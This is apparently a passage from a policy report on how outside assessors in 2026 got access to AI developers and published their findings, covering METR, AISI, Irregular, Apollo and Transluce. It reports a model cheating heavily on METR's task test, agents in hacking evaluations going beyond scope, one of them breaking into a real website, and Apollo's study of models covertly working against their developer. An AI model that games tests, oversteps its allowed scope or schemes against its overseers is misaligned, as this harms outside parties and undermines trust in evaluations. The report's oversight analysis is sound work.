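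Someone would still have to decide which risks the fund would pay to test. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to approve a set of evaluation methods, with advice from industry, academia and non-profits. If the approved methods covered only weapons and hacking, the fund would not pay for independent tests of fraud. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and adjust the scope when new issues emerge. If an auditor hired to examine weapons risks discovered that a fraud ring was using the company's voice agent, the auditor could then investigate without first asking the company to amend the contract.

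## Case reports on access and publication in 2026

An auditor who learns that a fraud ring is using a company's voice agent can investigate only if the company gives access to that product, and can warn the public only if nobody blocks the report. In 2026, outside assessors of AI developers often had to accept limits on both access and publication. Four cases show who set the assessors' questions, what they could see and who could withhold their findings.

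### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, mainly to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR chose this test and also judged the model against a threshold OpenAI had written, the Critical level for AI self-improvement, but neither the test nor the threshold is about misuse.

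OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual refusals. It also let METR see the model's raw reasoning. METR received updated answers to a questionnaire from its earlier work on the *Frontier Risk Report*.

The model cheated so often on the test that METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI.

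METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR understood informally that the teams would check for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone.

OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If the questionnaire answers had shown that the company did not monitor one of its internal services, METR could have raised this with OpenAI, but OpenAI could have stopped METR from telling anyone else. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Either side can end an informal understanding whenever it wants. OpenAI also reviews outside work for factual accuracy, and such a review can easily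 turn into an argument about what the facts mean.

### Hacking tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, while AISI and Irregular were each measuring how well models could hack, some of the models acted on real systems outside the tests. OpenAI (2026) described both incidents on 4 August and stressed that they were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. This is the only one of the four cases in which outsiders were testing a skill that criminals want.

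AISI chose to test whether agents could get through three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It switched off the filters that block hacking requests and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, and it considers the lack of instructions on internet use a possible cause. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and stopped the related evaluations.

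Irregular had meant to keep its test off the internet, but a set-up mistake connected the models, and one broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular paused the evaluations, began its own audit, and told other developers about related incidents in the same testing environment.

These findings all came out fairly quickly. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and AISI notified it on 3 August and published its own account. Keeping Irregular's case quiet would have been difficult because outsiders had suffered the damage.

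The incidents showed why it is difficult to test for cyber misuse. A criminal attacking a hospital would have internet access, so testing a model without it can make the model look less dangerous than it is. But if the model has internet access, a tester's mistake can harm someone outside the test. Evaluators could stock an isolated network with tools an attacker might download, though they would have to guess which ones the model would use.

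OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review also covers monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and the reporting of incidents. Tighter rules are sensible after a model under test has broken into someone's website, but they could also give the developer more say over the test conditions. If a developer refuses internet access, its model will probably get a lower hacking score. Readers of the result need to know which conditions the evaluator asked for and did not get.

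The pause did not end hacking tests by outside groups. OpenAI published Irregular's results for Astra on 3 September, five weeks after Irregular reported the problem, although Irregular may have done some of that work before the pause. The stopped evaluations may be one reason OpenAI's report on Astra has no hacking results from AISI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees to explain the material to them. Three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than people at judging it.

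Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for that investigation, and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believes the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

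Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied doing. The three dismissed employees also warned in a letter that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

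OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said it had also uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. Their statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what the three did wrong, because the company generally keeps such matters private.

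Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can speak to an evaluator in good faith and still pass on information the company's rules forbid them to share.

The effect on outside assessment may be much the same whichever account is right. Suppose an engineer knows that her company switched off the fraud filter on one product to make it faster. An auditor testing a different product will not find this, and the engineer is unlikely to mention it if she thinks she could lose her job for doing so. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. A company that wants useful assessments could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an assessor and whom to ask when they are unsure.

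### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a period, with access to internal models, data and staff. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in bringing such people in. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the wording. The assignments are:

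- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.
- **METR** will look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It has also provisionally agreed to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
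- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models as they train, to help OpenAI find faults and improve alignment, meaning whether models do what people intend. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments covers what a person might do with a model. Transluce's covers manipulation only as a fault in the model's own behaviour, so it would not show whether a propagandist could use the model to sway an election. OpenAI describes the first phase as covering "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", but most frauds on the public would involve released products.

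OpenAI's plans in September were broader. It had published four areas for outside assessment, and two of them dealt with misuse. In one, described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), assessors with "grey box" access would test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Grey box access normally means that testers know something about how the safeguards work. The other, listed in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, covers chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. Neither area explicitly includes fraud or sexual images.

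The independent assessors now working inside OpenAI do not check for misuse in this phase, though a reader could easily assume that they do. Other outsiders examine some misuse risks. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI in-depth access to its systems so that AISI could attack the safeguards against biological misuse, in an arrangement not tied to any one release. SecureBio and Irregular test new models.

### How deep the access goes

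Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff do not have comparable access. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read selected internal tests, many records of earlier runs and some safety documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

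METR had proposed a more extensive assessment in October. It wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work would be "less expansive" than the proposal. METR can still set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

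Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI first. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

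By December, Apollo was also complaining about limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article also reports that Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the complaint is consistent with the terms Apollo had already described.

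Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing capable assessors when nobody had forced it to, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is harsher, but OpenAI and the assessors have themselves published most of the restrictions it criticises.

The access comes with strict security. OpenAI supplies the devices and workspace for Transluce's team and can screen its members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These arrangements could let outsiders handle dangerous material, such as a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, without taking copies away. They would be at least as useful for testing biological misuse as for studying alignment. Screening also gives the developer a veto over individual assessors, so a report should mention any rejections.

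### Who can hold back the embedded assessors' findings

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, so it would learn if Transluce found that one of these models deceived its testers far more often than the public version, but readers of the report would not.

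OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

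These terms are better than those METR had in June because they give the assessors an explicit right to describe the effect of what they leave out. They still depend heavily on the company's cooperation. In the case of the engineer who knew about the fraud filter, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's statement, but perhaps not what the statement was.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

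Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test safeguards inside Anthropic. These could include the filters that stop customers from getting help with weapons or fraud, so Faculty's assignment has more room to cover misuse than any of the four at OpenAI. But the announcement, as CNBC describes it, does not specify which safeguards Faculty will test or which kinds of misuse it will consider. Anthropic said that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Without such standards, Anthropic and Faculty can agree on a wide or narrow scope, and the public might never know which they chose.

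### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which help to compare these cases. The last column of the table gives roughly the most an auditor could conclude with the access in the middle column.

| Level | Access | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system and selected internal information, for weeks or a few months | The claims about this system fit what the company showed the auditor |
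| AAL-2 | Decision records and staff across the company, and a sample of its tests to rerun | The company's practices match its claims, unless it has carefully hidden something |
| AAL-3 | All models, over several years | The same, with much less taken on trust |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | The claims hold even if the company has tried to deceive the auditor |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at or just below AAL-1. METR saw some internal information, but it mainly tested one model and had to rely on OpenAI for other evidence. The hacking tests by AISI and Irregular fall outside the scale because they are evaluations rather than audits. The dismissals matter for reaching AAL-2, because that level depends on staff across the company speaking freely.

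The embedded assessments by Apollo, METR and Transluce fit AAL-1. Each covers a training run, a handful of models or a set of tests. Apollo's access to internal records and staff resembles AAL-2, but it can't interview people across the company without OpenAI's approval. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Extending all four to AAL-2 would make their findings about unintended behaviour more reliable, but they still wouldn't examine fraud.

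### Illinois's rules on access and redaction

From 2028, SB 315 will give auditors in Illinois a legal right to the material they reasonably need, which none of these assessors had. A company that refused to hand over the minutes of a release decision would risk breaking the law, whereas OpenAI can decline a request from Transluce. But the right covers only material needed for the audit, and an auditor checking compliance with rules on catastrophic risk would struggle to show that records of ordinary fraud were necessary.

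The developer may redact the report before publishing it, but legislation can limit redactions. Under California's SB 53, for example, a company that redacts the documents it must publish may do so only to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

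Under that standard, a company could redact a prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a virus, but it could much less easily justify removing the sentence "We did not examine fraud". However, SB 315 does not require the auditor to write that sentence, and limits on redaction don't help readers if the auditor leaves it out.

### What a redacted report can still disclose

Some findings have to stay private until the company has fixed the problem, and OpenAI's September principles give developers time to do so before publication, as Constantin explains. Confidentiality can also widen access, because a company will show outsiders more if it trusts them not to share it. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

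These reasons apply to the details of a finding much more than to a description of what the assessor examined. Evaluators and developers already disclose, or have promised to disclose, most of what a reader would need in order to judge scope:

- **The risks and conditions that each claim covers.** OpenAI's September document defines a safety claim as one that evidence can test, and expects it to name these along with its assumptions and limits.
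- **The models, access and time that the assessor had.** METR listed what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transluce announced the length of its assessment in advance.
- **Requests that the developer refused.** Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.
- **Questions that the assessor could not answer.** Apollo has promised to include these in both of its reports.
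- **Conclusions that depend on private evidence.** METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic report, tries to mark each of them.
- **The effect of redactions.** An outsider can judge this after reading both versions, as METR did with drafts of an Anthropic report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
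- **Who could block publication.** METR explained OpenAI's legal right to do so, even though OpenAI had not used it.

The list omits risks that nobody asked the assessor to examine. Apollo's promise, for example, concerns gaps in its work on whether models act against their developer, so its reports need not mention fraud. An auditor could state what it left out in a single paragraph. It could write that three people spent four weeks testing whether the public version of one model helps with biological weapons, and that the company would not supply a version without refusals. It could add that the company removed two passages, neither of which affects the conclusion, and that the audit did not cover fraud, manipulation, sexual images or the company's voice agent.

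A company might object that publishing the gaps in an audit's coverage would tell criminals where to look. The objection has some force when the gap is specific, such as an untested filter on one product. The auditor could report that gap to the board or a regulator first, and publish it once the company has dealt with it. The objection is much weaker for whole categories of misuse, such as fraud. A fraud ring can find out in an afternoon whether a voice agent will imitate somebody's grandson. If the audit report never mentions fraud, a bank deciding whether to trust that agent with its customers can't tell whether anyone has checked.
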